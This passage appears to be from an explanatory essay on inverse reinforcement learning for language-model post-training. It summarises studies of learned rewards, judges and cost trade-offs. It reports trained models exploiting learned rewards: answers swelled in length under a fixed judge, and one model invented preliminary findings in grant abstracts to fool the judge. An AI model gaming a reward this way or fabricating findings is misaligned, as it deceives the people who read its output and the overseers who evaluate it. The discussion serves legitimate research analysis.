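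Developers of language models thus chose to store the whole past. Kasenberg and colleagues had dismissed this option and correctly warned that the learner would almost never encounter the same state twice. A table of rewards for whole conversations would therefore be useless, so the learner has to work out which features of one conversation matter in another.

Neural networks often learn which features of the state matter, but the state itself doesn't identify them. Suppose that in every training conversation about a sensitive subject, the user gives only one instruction. A reward for following the latest instruction fits those conversations, and so does one that treats any refusal as permanent. The two differ only when a user changes their mind, so a learner with a complete memory of the conversation can still infer the wrong rule for using it.

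The state also includes only the current conversation, so a promise the assistant made last week is missing unless someone adds a record of it, just as the patient's last signal was missing from the care robot's state.

### Is fine-tuning already inverse reinforcement learning?

Interest in demonstrations has returned partly because learned rewards can be exploited. A model trained against a fixed reward may find bad answers that score well. Developers of reasoning models have therefore often replaced learned rewards with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, but most tasks have no such check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that comparisons can be noisy and expensive to collect, and suggests that demonstrations may provide richer information on open-ended tasks.

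*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes IRL as fine-tuning with one extra condition, that the model's behaviour must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can take any form, this condition rules out very little. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is already a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft Q-learning. Their proof treats the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens as Q-values. Without discounting, this leads to

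log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where π is the model's policy and s′ is the text after token a. The logarithm of each token's probability is therefore a reward plus a difference in potentials, which is potential shaping again.

The equivalence holds, but it does not mean that fine-tuning recovers what the writers wanted. As in the maze studies, calling the logarithms rewards adds no information about the demonstrators.

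Li, Vu and colleagues then fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations and used the rewards to train them further, by reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared the models' answers with those from before reinforcement learning. When the reward was just the logarithm of each token's probability, the new answers won only 40 to 51% of comparisons. These logarithms are never positive, so the reward favours short answers. When the researchers subtracted the logarithm of the token's probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, the new answers won 55 to 67%.

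The improvement therefore depended on the subtraction, which rewards tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning and so pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. This can be useful. In one example, the reward was low at the exact digit where a calculation of overtime pay went wrong. The experiment did not include training on people's comparisons, so it cannot show which source of data is better.

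### Judges that learn from demonstrations

Other researchers train a judge to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and reward the model when the judge mistakes its answers for demonstrations. This method avoids the impossible sum by using the model's answers in place of the 10⁴⁷ alternatives. In effect, it compares each demonstration with the model's answers and assumes that the demonstration is better. That assumption is reasonable while the model is worse than the demonstrators, but once the model is better, the judge may penalise it for improving.

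In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) built a very simple judge that uses eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare its answers with the original model's. The table leaves out ties.

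| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Learned reward, without fine-tuning first | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct training on preferred and rejected answers | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the learned reward | 85.8% |

IRL did worse than cloning (fine-tuning on demonstrations) when used instead of it, but was useful as a second stage. With only 500 demonstrations, IRL alone did better than fine-tuning, by 64.6% to 57.9%. It also did better than training on preferred and rejected answers, but this is weak evidence against preference comparisons because nobody had compared the answers. The researchers labelled each demonstration as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The results also varied between models. On a model from another family,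 using the learned reward after fine-tuning gave a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 75.9% for using the plain ratings.

The simple judge made one fault easy to find. When the researchers kept the judge fixed after its first round of training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. The cause was visible in the judge's weights, which rewarded length. Retraining the judge during the process kept the average near 648 tokens. This supports Arnold and colleagues' demand for something people can inspect after a mistake, which in this case was a learned reward.

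In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used large language models as judges instead. The model being trained could reason before it answered, but the judge saw only the answer. The researchers compared this method with fine-tuning on the same answers and with reinforcement learning from an automatic check, on three tasks with exact solutions.

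| Task | Fine-tuning | Automatic check | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

These figures are for the best judge on each task. The large gap in multiplication probably has little to do with inferring a reward. The demonstrations gave products without any working, so fine-tuning taught the model to state a product at once, while the other two methods let it work the product out. On chemical formulas, where working seems to matter less, plain fine-tuning beat both other methods by a wide margin. Training with the learned judge also ran longer than training with the automatic check. Larger judges did better, so the reward may have relied partly on arithmetic ability the judge already had.

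Earlier attempts were less successful. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a model and a critic together on experts' answers, but according to Bou and colleagues, the model remained less accurate than one trained with automatic checks.

Bou and colleagues also tested writing, where no automatic check exists. In one experiment, the demonstrations were abstracts of biomedical papers, but the researchers prompted the model only to write a credible research abstract. A fixed judge with information that the subject was biomedical led the model to write about microplastics in Pacific oysters in 125 of 128 attempts. A judge that kept learning led it to write varied biomedical abstracts.

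In the hardest test, the model wrote abstracts for grant applications from their titles. Biomedical researchers saw a real abstract beside a generated one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 37% when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the fake and 44% when the same model wrote it before this training. But later versions had learned to mention preliminary findings, which the model must have made up because it had only a title to work from. Real abstracts often report such findings, so inventing them makes a fake more convincing. A judge that sees only the text cannot distinguish invented findings from those of work the scientists had done.

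This kind of judge also does not produce a lasting description of what people want. As the model's answers become more like the demonstrations, the judge has fewer differences to detect. On multiplication, its accuracy fell almost to chance, although its scores still tracked how far wrong an answer was. The learned reward mainly shows what this particular model should change next, which is enough for imitation. Russell's proposal, however, needed a reward that a machine could rely on in situations nobody had demonstrated.

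### Cost and available data

Google had records of millions of trips because people already used its maps. Asking drivers to compare routes would have cost extra, and most would have driven only one of the two. Companies building AI assistants had no similar record of experts answering every kind of question, but they could generate pairs of answers cheaply and pay people to choose between them.

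Developers can have good reason to collect comparisons instead of demonstrations simply because comparisons are cheaper, even if each one is less informative. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write a good answer and 3 minutes to compare two. If one demonstration is as informative as five comparisons, comparisons still provide twice as much information for the same money. Comparisons could therefore be popular even if demonstrations are better evidence of what people want. The survey of IRL for language models attributes their popularity largely to how easily annotation can be scaled up.

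The success of inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps is similarly limited as evidence that it can learn human values. The destination is known, most drivers are competent, and roads change little from day to day. An assistant that advises people on whether to leave a job has none of these advantages.

Demonstrations are also getting cheaper because language models can now write them. GPT-5.1 wrote all 4,000 demonstrations for adults and children in the experiment by Wiliński and colleagues. Lower prices may lead more developers to use IRL, but a reward inferred from GPT-5.1's answers describes what GPT-5.1 does when asked to write for a child. Someone would still have to ask parents whether they want those answers.
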